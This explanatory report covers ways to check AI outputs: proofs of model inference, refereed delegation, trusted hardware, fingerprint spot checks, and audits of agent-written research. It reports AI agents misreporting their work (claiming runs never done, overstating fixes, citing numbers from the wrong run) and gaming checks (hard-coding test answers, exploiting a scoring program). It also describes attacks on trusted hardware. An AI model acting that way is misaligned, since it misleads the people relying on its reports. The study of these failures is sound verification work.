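A log can show that a script ran, but a reader who can't see the patients' records has to trust its output. The group member who checked (A) had the script, the data and a few minutes to spare, which most outsiders don't. Someone who doubts a commercial language model's answer usually has no access to the weights, and a large model's weights can take up 400 gigabytes, so rerunning the model also takes expensive hardware. Methods of verifiable computation let such people confirm, without repeating the whole run, that a given program ran on given inputs.

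| Method | What the checker relies on | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic proof | Mathematical assumptions and a correct checking program | Currently about 40 to 95 times the original run for language models |
| Refereed delegation | At least one of two providers being honest | A second full run |
| Trusted hardware | The chip's maker, and nobody having tampered with the machine | Little |
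| Spot checks | A random sample, and cheating that looks different from rounding | Reruns of a small share |

### From a program to a short proof

To build a cryptographic proof, the prover first writes every addition and multiplication in the program as an equation that links its inputs to its output. If all the equations hold, the program ran correctly. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes three building blocks that recur in proofs about neural networks.

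Whoever ran the program, called the prover, first commits to all the intermediate values. A commitment is a short fingerprint of those values, often built from hashes. The prover can't change the values afterwards, but can reveal selected ones and show that they match the fingerprint.

Next, the prover has to show that billions of equations hold without sending billions of values. Many systems turn this into a claim about one enormous sum and use the sumcheck protocol, which checks a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n rounds. Take

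g(x, y) = 2x + y + 3xy,

where x and y can each be 0 or 1. The four values are 0, 1, 2 and 6, so the sum is 9. The check goes like this:

1. The prover sends the line s₁(x) = 7x + 1, which is g(x, 0) + g(x, 1). The checker confirms that s₁(0) + s₁(1) = 1 + 8 = 9.
2. The checker picks a random x, say 5, for which s₁ gives 36. The prover sends s₂(y) = 16y + 10, which is g(5, y), and the checker confirms that s₂(0) + s₂(1) = 10 + 26 = 36.
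3. The checker picks a random y, say 3, for which s₂ gives 58, and confirms that g(5, 3) is also 58. In a real proof, this last value comes from the commitment.

A prover who claimed that the sum was 10 would have to send a different line in the first round. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so the false line almost certainly gives a wrong value at the random x. The prover must then defend that value in the next round. As in Freivalds' check, the random numbers must be chosen after the prover answers. In practice the prover computes them from a hash of everything sent so far, so the proof becomes a file that anyone can check later.

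The third building block is a lookup table for functions, such as exponentials, that are awkward to write as equations. The prover shows that each input-output pair it used appears in the table.

These proofs use whole numbers modulo a large prime, so a false statement can pass as true. Modulo 7, for example, 3 × 5 = 1, because 15 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a proof system for language models, uses a prime of about 2.1 billion, so it has to prove that no equation involves numbers large enough to wrap around.

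A proof is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing about the private values except that the claim holds. It is succinct if it is short and quick to check compared with the computation.

Writing equations for every new program would be tedious, so a zero-knowledge virtual machine uses one set of equations for the instructions of a simple processor. The prover shows that each step of the run followed them. Jolt, a 2024 design that Solberg cites, does this largely with table lookups. Such a machine would suit (A), since comparing two averages over 240 patients takes very little arithmetic, though someone might have to rewrite the script without its usual statistics library. Large language models do billions of operations for every token, so provers for these models use equations designed for matrix multiplication.

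### What it costs to prove a language model's answer

These proofs have become much faster to produce in two years. In 2024, zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed a prompt of 2,048 tokens. In 2025, *zkGPT* needed less than 25 seconds for GPT-2, a tiny model by current standards. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proved the computation of whole replies from GPT-2.

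Two much larger demonstrations, Solberg's and FlashProve, followed in November 2026. Anthropic built FlashProve with academic partners and released it as open source. The aim is for a provider to commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it (Anthropic, *Progress on provable inference for large language models*, 2026). Pogorelec gives the main figures in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). The table also includes Attestable, a commercial system that Xia and colleagues list.

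| System | Model | Hardware | Tokens proved per second | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | One A100 GPU | 2.6 | Under 0.2 MB | – |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million | One server, no GPU | 2.9 | – | 1–3.7 s |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | One H100 GPU | 53 | 4.6–8.3 MB | – |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 44 | 141 MB | 19 s |
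| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion (17 billion used per token) | One H100 GPU | 110 | 19 MB | 17–21 s |

The speeds aren't strictly comparable. FlashProve's 110 tokens a second is for batches of 24 requests and includes prompt tokens. Proving a single next token after a 1,024-token prompt takes 58.8 seconds, according to *Maverick* (2026), which describes a rival method. Some published figures are projections. *NanoZK* (2026) gives about two minutes for GPT-2 on GPUs, which it projects from smaller tests on ordinary processors.

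The two November systems also prove different things. By default, a FlashProve proof covers one token, the model's top choice after the given text. An optional mode covers every token of a reply but applies a looser test. Sable's proof covers the whole reply, including any random choices and the decision to stop. Unlike Sable's proofs, FlashProve's hide the model's weights. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 Sable proofs would leak enough to reconstruct a secret model, so for now Sable suits auditors of models whose weights are already public.

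A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as generating the same text with Solberg's own software. At public GPU prices, the proof costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens and 28 cents for 16,384. FlashProve's overhead is about 72 times, or 94 times under the heaviest load tested. Proving training still has a much higher overhead. Xia and colleagues cite two to four minutes to prove one step of a light form of fine-tuning, roughly a thousand times as long as the step itself.

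Both systems also make the model less accurate. Ordinary inference rounds differently from run to run, so they replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 picks the same next token as the ordinary model 86.3% of the time. The provider has to serve this slightly worse version to customers, because a proof about it doesn't cover the ordinary one. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to prove ordinary inference instead. Proving a test case on a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds, and part of the argument that its proofs hide the private values is still unproven.

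Programs that do the checking can have bugs too. Anthropic's team proved FlashProve's protocol correct in Lean, but Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match. This is the fidelity problem again, and people have to compare the three by hand.

Proving one important answer from an open model with about 30 billion parameters is now practical, taking a minute or two and costing a few cents. Proving an agent's whole session is harder because it can involve dozens of model calls and a very long context. Solberg's attempt to prove a sequence of about 32,000 tokens ran out of GPU memory.

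The overhead is much smaller if the client does part of the work. In *Maverick* (unrelated to the Llama model of that name, which was one of its test cases), the client sends the large matrix multiplications to a server and checks the results against stored random combinations of the weights, much as in Freivalds' method. For Llama 4, the client stores 3.3 gigabytes instead of 400, and the server does no extra work. But the check convinces only that client, because it depends on random numbers that the server must not know.

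### Two providers and a referee

Refereed delegation avoids most of the cryptography by giving two providers the same job. If their answers match, the client accepts. If they differ, a referee with very little computing power can find out who is wrong, using a method that Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum described in 2011.

Suppose the job has a million steps. Each provider can supply a hash of the computer's entire memory after any step. The providers agree at step 0, because they started from the same program and data, and disagree at step 1,000,000. The referee asks both for their hash at the halfway point. If the hashes match, the trouble lies in the second half, and otherwise there is a disagreement to find in the first half. Here is how the search begins if the providers first differ at step 618,034:

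| Round | Step compared | Hashes | Range that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | Same | 500,000 to 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 750,000 | Different | 500,000 to 750,000 |
| 3 | 625,000 | Different | 500,000 to 625,000 |
| 4 | 562,500 | Same | 562,500 to 625,000 |

Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, the referee needs at most 20 rounds to find that the hashes match at step 618,033 and differ at step 618,034. The referee then gets the memory contents from before step 618,034, checks them against the hash that both providers accepted, and runs the step. At least one provider's hash won't match the result. If the memory is large, a provider can send only the parts that the step uses, with hashes to show that they come from the agreed memory.

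*Verde* (2025) applies this to machine learning training and inference. Two honest providers with different GPUs could get different results because of rounding, so the calculation has to give identical bits on both machines.

The client gets the right answer as long as at least one provider is honest. If both substitute the same cheaper model, their answers match and no dispute starts. Both providers also need the inputs and the weights, which makes the method a poor choice for patients' records or for a model its owner keeps secret.

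### Hardware that signs what it loaded

A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the hardware encrypts and isolates so that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read or change what happens inside. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup that joins an Intel processor to NVIDIA GPUs and encrypts the link between them. At launch, the hardware measures the software it loads and signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Through this process, called remote attestation, someone elsewhere can check the signature and, if the build is reproducible, compare the measurement with one computed from public source code.

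*Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) proposes this for research. A researcher packages the analysis in a container, runs it on a protected virtual machine and collects the signed report. The group could do this for (A) without showing anyone its patients' records. But the launch measurement covers only the software, so the program should also hash the data file and the result, then have the hardware sign those hashes.

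Researchers keep finding ways to break the isolation. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of the technology, lists several. WeSee (2024) used malicious interrupts, which are signals that make a processor pause to handle something else. BadRAM (2025) and Battering RAM (2026) made different memory addresses refer to the same location in memory. TEE.fail (2026) put a device on the connection between the processor and its memory. Attacks like TEE.fail require physical access to the machine, but the provider who owns it has that access and may be the party under suspicion. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) therefore seeks assurance about which data centre a protected machine is in.

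The software inside can also be at fault. Miller (2026) describes two recent incidents at companies that sell protected inference in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*. At Phala, the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI, the hardware worked as intended, but the model-serving software inside had administrative functions with no password. Between 6 and 8 November 2026, an attacker used a second bug to reach one of these functions and ran malicious code. Volunteer reviewers had noted the missing password in August but missed the two flaws that the attacker combined.

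An attestation identifies the code, but somebody still has to read that code carefully. Miller found that four volunteer reviews of another provider's encryption, including one by Miller, had all missed the same flaw.

### Spot checks with fingerprints

A provider can serve requests as usual and keep a small fingerprint of each calculation. A checker with the same model then reruns a random sample of the requests and compares the fingerprints.

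Ong and colleagues' *TOPLOC* (2025) takes its fingerprint from the hidden state, the list of numbers a model computes before choosing a token. The provider stores the largest values and their positions in compressed form. The checker runs the model over the prompt and the finished reply, then compares the values at the same positions. Different hardware normally produces small differences, so the check passes if they stay below set thresholds. Checking is faster than generating the reply because the checker already has all the tokens and can process them together.

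The *TOPLOC* fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. In tests, it detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and had no false positives. A later method, Activation-DiFR, detects a model compressed to 4-bit numbers from two tokens of output. Given one honest output and one from the compressed model, it ranks the compressed model's output as more suspicious more than 99.9% of the time.

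These results cover only particular kinds of cheating, and a provider who knows the thresholds might find a substitute that stays within them. The checker also needs the weights, so only the provider or an auditor with special access can rerun a secret model.

Sampling works well against a provider who cheats regularly. If the provider swaps the model on 5% of requests, the chance that 100 random checks all miss it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. But sampling gives little assurance about a single important answer, because a checker who reruns 1% of requests will probably not rerun that one.

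Checking only a sample of replies could also make cryptographic proofs affordable. If a provider signed every reply and clients chose one in a hundred at random for a full proof, an overhead of 72 to 94 times would add 72% to 94% to the computing bill. Clients would have to choose after receiving the replies, because otherwise the provider could run the computation correctly only for the chosen ones.

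### Correct execution and true output

For a language model, Solberg writes the statement to be proved as

y = F(W, x, r),

where W is the model's weights, x the prompt, r the random seed and y the reply. A proof shows that this equation holds for the weights behind a particular commitment. The equation can hold when y is false, when somebody invented x, and when F was the wrong tool for the question.

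Suppose the group publishes its script for (A), a hash of the patient file, and a zero-knowledge proof that the script prints 12.4% and p = 0.03 when it runs on that file. A journal can then check the arithmetic without seeing the patient records. But the proof is valid even though the script still drops the 42 patients who missed a visit. A statistician can find the line that drops them by reading the script, which is a good reason to publish it even when the records stay private.

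A better solution is to add requirements to the statement being proved. For example, if the statement required that all 240 patients entered the final comparison, the group could not produce a proof from the run on 198. This works for any requirement that someone thinks of and can write as a program.

The group could produce an equally valid proof from an invented patient file. To prevent that, the clinics could sign each score when they record it, and the proof could include a check of every signature. The reader would then have to trust the clinics to record scores honestly, which is probably easier to justify than trusting the group, since the clinics don't know what the analysis will find.

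A proof achieves much less for (F), "the remaining risk is low". It can show that a certain model wrote the sentence after receiving a certain prompt, and that nobody edited it afterwards. This has some value if the model has a good record of judging such risks, but the sentence is still the model's opinion. The group could ask the model fifty times and show its funder only the most reassuring answer, and the proof for that answer would still be valid.

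A proof of inference also does not cover the tools. If the tests failed but the harness gives the model a passing result, the model may report a pass, and the proof will confirm that the model wrote that report. Basu's signed receipts for tool calls cover the tools and require far less computation, but they depend on the harness recording results truthfully.

### Confidential data, and which model answered

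Proofs and trusted hardware are most useful when the computation is simple to state and the checker can't have the inputs. In the insurance example, the company could commit to its pricing rule once and prove to each applicant that this rule determined their tier. Applicants would know that the company applied the same rule to everyone, even if the rule stayed secret.

These proofs can also confirm which model answered. A provider might secretly route requests to a cheaper model, and Pogorelec points out that an outside evaluator can't tell whether the model it tested is the one customers get. With proofs, the evaluator and the customer can each check their replies against the same commitment. If both checks pass, the same weights produced both sets of replies, and neither party needs to see the weights to confirm this.

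The commitment doesn't establish the model's name, because the provider attaches the name. For an open model that uses Sable, anyone can download the weights and recompute the commitment. For a secret model, the evaluator's report should include the commitment so that customers can tell which weights were tested.

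## Data analysis: tracing and recomputing reported numbers

Claim (A) gives a difference of 12.4% and a p-value of 0.03. A script printed both numbers, so this looks like the easiest line in the report to check. But a reader who believes the sentence accepts five things at once, and each needs different artifacts:

| What the reader accepts | What a checker needs |
|---|---|
| The number follows from the code and data | The script, the data file and the software environment |
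| The number comes from the run that the sentence describes | Output files that identify their runs, and a link from the sentence to one of them |
| The analysis is the one described | The code and a full description of the method |
| Other reasonable analyses would agree | The raw data and a list of alternatives |
| The data are sound | The clinics' records and, in the end, new patients |

Rerunning the script is enough to check the claim in the top row, but artifacts help less with the rows further down. Comparing code with a description takes judgement, nobody can list every reasonable analysis, and no file can prove that a nurse wrote down the score a patient gave.

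### Recomputing published results by the thousand

Several economics journals have long required authors to publish a replication package, which contains the data and code behind an article. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) used a language model to try to reproduce the original calculations in 4,452 of these packages from five leading journals and compare the results with the published ones. The workflow flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices (78%).

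A flag means that the workflow's results differ from the published ones. The cause could be a coding error that overturns the conclusion, a typing error in an appendix, or a mistake by the workflow itself. Schwartz and colleagues treat reproduction partly as a test of whether the workflow has interpreted the original code correctly, and they are still improving the workflow as they learn from individual cases.

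An article also contains a lot of numbers that could fail to match. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, counted an average of 296 filled table cells in 48 social-science papers. If each cell independently had a one in 200 chance of a mismatch, the share of articles with at least one would be

1 − 0.995²⁹⁶ ≈ 77%.

So a flag rate of 78% is compatible with nearly all the published numbers being right.

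People who recheck papers by hand report more reassuring results. *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (Brodeur, Mikola and Cook, 2024) describes a project that rechecked claims from 110 papers in economics and political science. Over 85% of the results were fully reproducible by computer, yet about a quarter of the studies had coding errors, not counting minor problems such as missing packages. These figures are compatible because rerunning faulty code reproduces its errors.

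The result also depends on which data file the checker starts from. Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026) report in *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* that 58.2% of the articles that teams rechecked from the journal were fully reproducible from the authors' final dataset, but only 28.4% from the raw data. The hard part was reconstructing how the authors had cleaned the data and which participants they had excluded.

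The same thing could happen with (A). If, while cleaning the file, the agent had dropped the 42 patients who missed a visit and delivered only the remaining 198 rows, its script would not show the exclusion. The group should therefore ask for the raw file and every step from there to the printed number.

A language model can do much of this work without producing any of the numbers. *Scaling Reproducibility* (2026) describes a workflow in which the model assigns the tasks and deterministic programs do the computing. Models can also make later checks faster. In 496 articles, Schwartz and colleagues found a way to run a calculation more than ten times faster with similar or greater accuracy.

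### A real number from the wrong run

An agent that conducts a whole study produces many runs and has to pick the right numbers from them for its report. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, gave nine agents fifteen open research problems, mostly from current and former scientists at US national laboratories. One problem was how much hardware noise a certain quantum algorithm can tolerate. Each scientist proposed a follow-up to their own published or forthcoming work and set the conditions it had to meet. The agents had no time limit, and each had to submit a paper with its code and logs.

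Another agent, running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, judged each of the 135 papers four times. None met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check, which covers faults that make a paper untrustworthy whatever its results. A single failed item fails the paper. The judge found mismatches between the paper and the code in 90 papers, numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence in 85, and claims of work that the writing agent had never done in 68. Many papers had more than one of these faults. Of the 21 papers that passed, GPT-6 Astra had written 11, GPT-5.6 Sol six and Claude Opus 5.5 four.

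Some agents checked their own work badly. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings each, but its launch script included only one setting. It then wrote a program to confirm that all the runs had finished, but the program took its list of runs from the launch script, so it reported 41 of 41 runs complete although four planned runs had never started.

People tend to call such failures fabrication. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, went back to the agents' files to see whether the word fits. They picked 256 numbers from 18 of the papers and looked for the source of each one by hand:

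| Label | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Traceable to the result that the paper describes | 158 |
| In the files, but only as some other quantity | 47 |
| Not found in the files | 6 |
| Not a result (a setting, for example) | 45 |

After adjustment for how the sample was drawn, about four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, metric or run. Some papers reported the result of a single run as an average over several. One reported 1.57 as a measure of the extra operations in a quantum circuit, but the 1.57 in its files was a step's running time in seconds.

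An obvious automatic test is to search the agent's files for each reported number. Suppose the research group complains about the missing patients, and the agent's revised report says that the score was 12.4% lower "among all 240 patients". The files contain these entries:

| File | Entry | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Results of run 5 | Difference in %, 198 patients with complete visits | 12.4 |
| Log of run 5 | Running time in seconds | 12.4 |
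| Results of run 7 | Difference in %, all 240 patients | 7.0 |

The search accepts 12.4 because it finds two matches, but one is for the wrong patients and the other is a running time. The entry that fits the sentence is 7.0. In the hand-labelled samples, a search of this kind accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also looks at the words around each number. If C is the set of words near the number in the paper, and E is the set of words that label an entry in the files, the entry's score is

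|C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| · √|C|).

The numerator counts the words the texts share, and the denominator lowers the score when the texts are long. The checker takes the best score among the entries that match the number. It then repeats the search with ten decoys, which are slightly different numbers, such as 0.4581 in place of 0.4583. It certifies the number only if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy's.

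One paper reported a half-chain entropy of 0.8749. Its files contained an entry of 0.87487 with nearly the same name. That match scored 0.38, and the checker certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which matched 24 entries. The highest-scoring match was a configuration setting, which scored only 0.11, so the checker didn't certify the result.

The checker certified 85 of the labelled numbers, and 78 of those were traceable. It certifies only about 23% of the numbers in these papers, and most of the numbers it did not certify were also traceable, so a missing certificate is weak evidence that a number is untraceable. A language model given the same evidence accepted nearly all the traceable numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. In a test on numbers that had not been used for tuning, 51 of the 52 that both methods accepted were traceable.

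This is good evidence that agents seldom make numbers up, at least on this benchmark. An agent may have computed even the six missing numbers and not saved them. But tracing numbers does not detect false claims about the work an agent did. The judge had failed papers for claiming ten random seeds when the agent ran nine, or 400 rounds of training when the logs show 320. A reader may care more about these false claims than about a misplaced decimal.

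The count of 114 failures also depends on the judge. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the papers again, using the same criteria but a different harness. It passed 12, while the original judge had passed six. Each judge gave nearly the same answers on repeat runs, so chance doesn't explain the gap. Nobody has compared the disputed verdicts with a human expert's. Both judges found the fewest faults in papers by OpenAI's agents, so an OpenAI model's bias toward its own company probably doesn't explain that result.

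Alfaqeeh and colleagues think most misattribution would disappear if agents inserted values directly from the results files instead of retyping them. That seems right, and it takes little effort. It wouldn't have helped with the original claim (A), where 12.4% was the script's correct output but the sentence didn't say whom the script had excluded.

### Whether the code does what the text describes

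A number can come from the right run and still belong to a different analysis from the one in the text. Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, looked for this in papers by five research agents, including one that they had built at Google. Each agent wrote fifteen papers on five computing problems, such as cutting the cost of sending data between cloud servers. The audit has four checks:

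- Score verification reruns the submitted code with the task's official scoring program and compares the result with the paper's. The two may differ by 1%, or by more if the score varies from run to run.
- The check for specification violations has language models look for code that breaks the task's rules, for example by hard-coding the answers to known test cases.
- Reference verification looks up every cited work in scholarly databases.
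- Method-code alignment has language models compare the paper's method section with the algorithm in the code.

| System | Score confirmed | Rules broken | Invented references | Method matches code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
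| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

The score column omits one of the five problems, because its scores depend partly on the speed of the hardware.

Some of the failures were again misattributions. One Sakana paper reported a score of 25.39, which came from a side experiment on a variant of the method, but the code it submitted scored 22.79. Other failures had little to do with whether the paper was true. Five of AutoResearchClaw's programs crashed because the environment wasn't fully captured and the checkers didn't have some helper files.

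AutoResearchClaw also did worst on matching the method in its paper to its code, because the part of the system that wrote the paper had no information about how the submitted program worked. It described algorithms from notes about the experiments instead.

ScientistOne's lead is less impressive than it looks, because the same team designed the system and the audit. Sakana's system was also built for machine-learning experiments and needed heavy adaptation, and Meng and colleagues advise against comparing it with the others on rules or methods. Language models' votes can also be wrong. One DeepScientist program raised its score by shuffling data in a way that exploited the scoring program, but only two of the five votes went against it, so the table lists it as clean. In ScientistOne's one failure, the paper described an evolutionary search guided by a language model, but the code was a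 fixed routing procedure that never called one.

ScientistOne keeps better records than the other systems. Its writer tags each number with a line of the experiment log, and a program checks that the line contains that number to within 5%. Of 639 numbers, 627 passed. The tag rules out a chance match elsewhere in the files, but the writer still chooses the line, and the 5% tolerance would let a logged 12.4 be reported as 12.9.

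A more demanding test is to have someone who has never seen the code rewrite it from the paper's description of the method. Kohler and colleagues did this for their 48 papers, all of which human checkers had already reproduced in full. A language model extracted each paper's description of its method and blanked out the numbers in the tables. An agent then received the description, the empty tables and the data, and wrote new code to fill in the tables. It could not see the paper, the original code or the results, because agents in early versions of the experiment often copied the published results when they could see them.

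For the three best agents, more than 85% of the estimated effects had the same sign as the original, and more than 70% fell within the original's 95% confidence interval. Most errors occurred because the papers didn't fully describe their methods, and a smaller share because agents misunderstood or ignored the descriptions. A mismatch can therefore reveal an incomplete description of the methods, even if the published number is correct. This is a replication as the term is used here, because the code is new, though Kohler and colleagues call it a reproduction.

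The result of such a test depends heavily on how agreement is defined. If an agent rewrote the analysis from the sentence in (A), it would probably use all 240 patients and get 7.0%. A difference of 12.4% with p = 0.03 has a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 24%, so 7.0% has the right sign and lies well inside the interval. Neither measure would reveal the missing patients. Kohler and colleagues also grade each number from A to F by its percentage deviation from the original, and 7.0% would get a D.

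It is harder to judge how much of this checking people can leave to AI. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which teams assessed reproducibility in quantitative social science. Teams of people with AI help did better than teams led by AI, but not better than teams working without it. Because trials take a long time to reach print, the teams probably used much weaker models than those available now.

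Newer models are better at finding mistakes. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested AI checkers on errors in policy-evaluation papers. The share of errors found rose from about 30% with the first reasoning models to 99% with the best model of July 2026. The 99% figure is for a set of single errors and doesn't count false alarms, which matter just as much to an author who has to answer them.

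### When sound analyses disagree

The group could trace 12.4% to the right run, describe the method fully, and still have a fragile result. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) cites a well-known 2018 study in which 29 research teams analysed the same football data to test whether referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. Such studies take months or years to organise, so researchers rarely run them.

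AI agents make it easier to run many analyses of the same data. Bertran and colleagues used four language models to run 4,946 analyses of three datasets: the football data, a trial of AI help for programmers, and a long-running survey of American voters. Each agent received the data, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, and made all the other choices itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four models, then audited the full record of each run and rejected those with invalid methods or invented results, leaving 3,303 analyses.

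Even these disagreed. In the survey data, some estimates of the effect of watching television news were positive and others negative. The agents had controlled for different numbers of factors, used different regression methods, calculated the uncertainty differently, or pooled different election years. They had to submit reproducible code, so a checker could rerun the analyses behind two opposite conclusions and confirm the arithmetic of both.

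The person instructing the agent could also steer the results. Asking the agent to look for analyses that supported the hypothesis had a large effect, while telling it that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible had only a modest one. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed between the most sceptical and most eager instructions by 34 percentage points on one dataset and 66 on another. The audit narrowed the gap by rejecting many of the runs with eager instructions, but didn't close it.

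(A) involves choices of the same kind. The agent could include all the patients or only those who attended every visit, keep or drop extreme scores, adjust for each patient's score before treatment or not, and compare the averages with Welch's test or with a test based on ranks. That makes 2⁴ = 16 analyses. If the treatment did nothing and the analyses were independent, the chance that at least one would give p < 0.05 is

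1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 56%.

The sixteen analyses use the same patients, so the true chance is lower, but still above the 5% that a reader expects. An agent can run all sixteen in a minute and report the best one, and anyone who recomputes that result will get the same number.

The usual remedy is a multiverse analysis, which runs every reasonable combination of choices and reports all the results. A specification curve charts the estimates in order of size, with the choices behind each one shown underneath. If fifteen of the sixteen analyses show a clear benefit, the group can stop worrying about these choices. If only the analyses without the 42 patients show one, a reader can see that the claim depends on excluding them. Bertran and colleagues want every AI-generated analysis to include a multiverse report and the exact prompts.

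The hard part of a multiverse analysis is deciding which analyses are reasonable. In a trial, patients may miss visits because the treatment made them ill, or because it worked and they saw no need to come back. Leaving these patients out can therefore bias the comparison, and most statisticians would prefer to keep them in. Giving equal weight to the analyses with and without them ignores this known weakness.

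The share of analyses that agree isn't a probability either. If twelve of the sixteen show a benefit, that doesn't make the benefit 75% likely, because adding a few near-copies of one analysis would change the share without adding any evidence. Someone who chooses the list of analyses after seeing the results can get almost any share they like, so the group should fix the list first. AI analysts can generate the alternatives so that nobody has to write the list by hand, but the models may all miss the same options, including some that people might consider.

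Bertran and colleagues also tried a narrower use that avoids some of these problems. They gave the agents the documented method of one human team from the football study and let them fill in the rest. The estimates clustered around that team's original result, so the choices the team hadn't written down had little effect on it. The group could do the same with its own method section before publishing (A).

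A simpler test of fragility is to remove pieces of the data. In 963 of 1,908 economics articles, Schwartz and colleagues found that removing a single unit of data changed a reported estimate by more than 100%. An article counts even if only one of its many estimates changes this much, and an estimate near zero can change by a large percentage without changing much, so the result doesn't mean that half of the articles are worthless. For example, an effect that goes from 0.1 to 0.25 has grown by 150%, but if the margin of error is plus or minus 2, neither figure is reliable. When the estimate is the main finding, though, readers would want to know that it depends on one firm or one village.

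Claim (A) would do fairly well here. Suppose the scores run from 0 to 100, each group has 99 patients, and the averages are 50 for the control group and 43.8 for the treated group. Removing a treated patient with a score of 100 lowers that group's average by

(100 − 43.8) / 98 ≈ 0.57,

which is less than a tenth of the 6.2-point difference. No other single removal has a larger effect, so (A) depends much less on any one patient than on the decision to leave out 42.

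### Whether the data are sound

All these checks start from the patient file, so recomputing an average can't reveal that somebody typed 20 instead of 70. But some errors can be detected from the reported numbers alone. Alfaqeeh and colleagues mention the GRIM test, which finds averages that are impossible for the number of people. If a clinic reports that 20 patients had an average score of 43.52, their scores must add up to 870.4, which is impossible if every score is a whole number. The test catches only careless errors, and someone who invented 20 whole-number scores and averaged them correctly would pass.

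To go further, the group needs records from outside its own file, such as the patients' original diaries or scores that the clinics signed when they recorded them. An auditor could compare a random sample of these with the file. If 100 entries all matched, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of the file's entries were wrong. The diaries may still be inaccurate, because patients forget or write what they think the doctor hopes to read. A reader who doubts the diaries needs a second trial with different patients, preferably run by different people.

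## Code changes: what builds, tests and proofs establish

Claim (B) reads "The patch fixes issue 218 and breaks nothing." Suppose issue 218 is that the service's monthly summary counts patients twice when a clinic uploads the same file twice. The agent's patch makes the service skip any file whose name it has seen before. The agent also adds a test, which uploads one file twice and checks that each patient appears once. If the group merges the patch, meaning that it adds the patch to the main version of its code, it relies on seven things:

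| What the group relies on | Artifact | What a checker can do |
|---|---|---|
| The change is the one the agent describes | The code before and after | Compare the two versions line by line |
| The program builds | The source code and its environment | Build it |
| The named tests pass | The tests and the command that runs them | Run them |
| The new test failed before the change | The old code and the new test | Run the new test on the old code |
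| The issue is resolved | The text of the issue, and tests of what it asks for | Look for cases that still go wrong |
| Nothing else broke | The existing tests, and both versions of the program | Look for behaviour that changed |
| The patch is worth merging | The code and the project's conventions | Ask the people who maintain the project |

A program can check the claims in the first four rows, usually within minutes, and this patch passes those checks. From the fifth row on, a checker can often show that a claim is false but seldom that it is true. This patch doesn't resolve the issue, because the service still counts a clinic's patients twice if the clinic renames its file before uploading it again. The patch has also broken something, because if a clinic corrects a mistake and uploads the file under its old name, the service now ignores the correction.

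### Unfaithful reports about real work

Yang and colleagues sampled 435 reports by coding agents and found that 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, meaning one that the agent's own records contradict or don't support. Some of the unsupported claims may still be true.

To find out what kinds of claim go wrong, they also collected sessions in which a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted the problem. Of the 339 claims they could classify, 235 (69.3%) overstated what the work had achieved. The rest misreported a number, an action or a test result, credited real work to the wrong file or version, or gave a faulty technical explanation. They couldn't settle another 56 claims from the records. Because the sample includes only mistakes that users noticed, it probably underrepresents those that are hard to notice.

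In several of these sessions, the agent made real edits and its tests passed. One agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and wrote "Done". But it had uploaded the work to a different place from the one the project was watching, so the requested change never arrived. Another announced that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check was for the previous version. A third tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program, saw it start in 19 milliseconds and told the user it should start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt.

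The user could have found the first two errors in seconds by comparing the Git identifier of the agent's work with that of the version the project had received or was running. Checking the plugin required actually starting it, which is also quick, but somebody had to notice that the stand-in was not the real thing.

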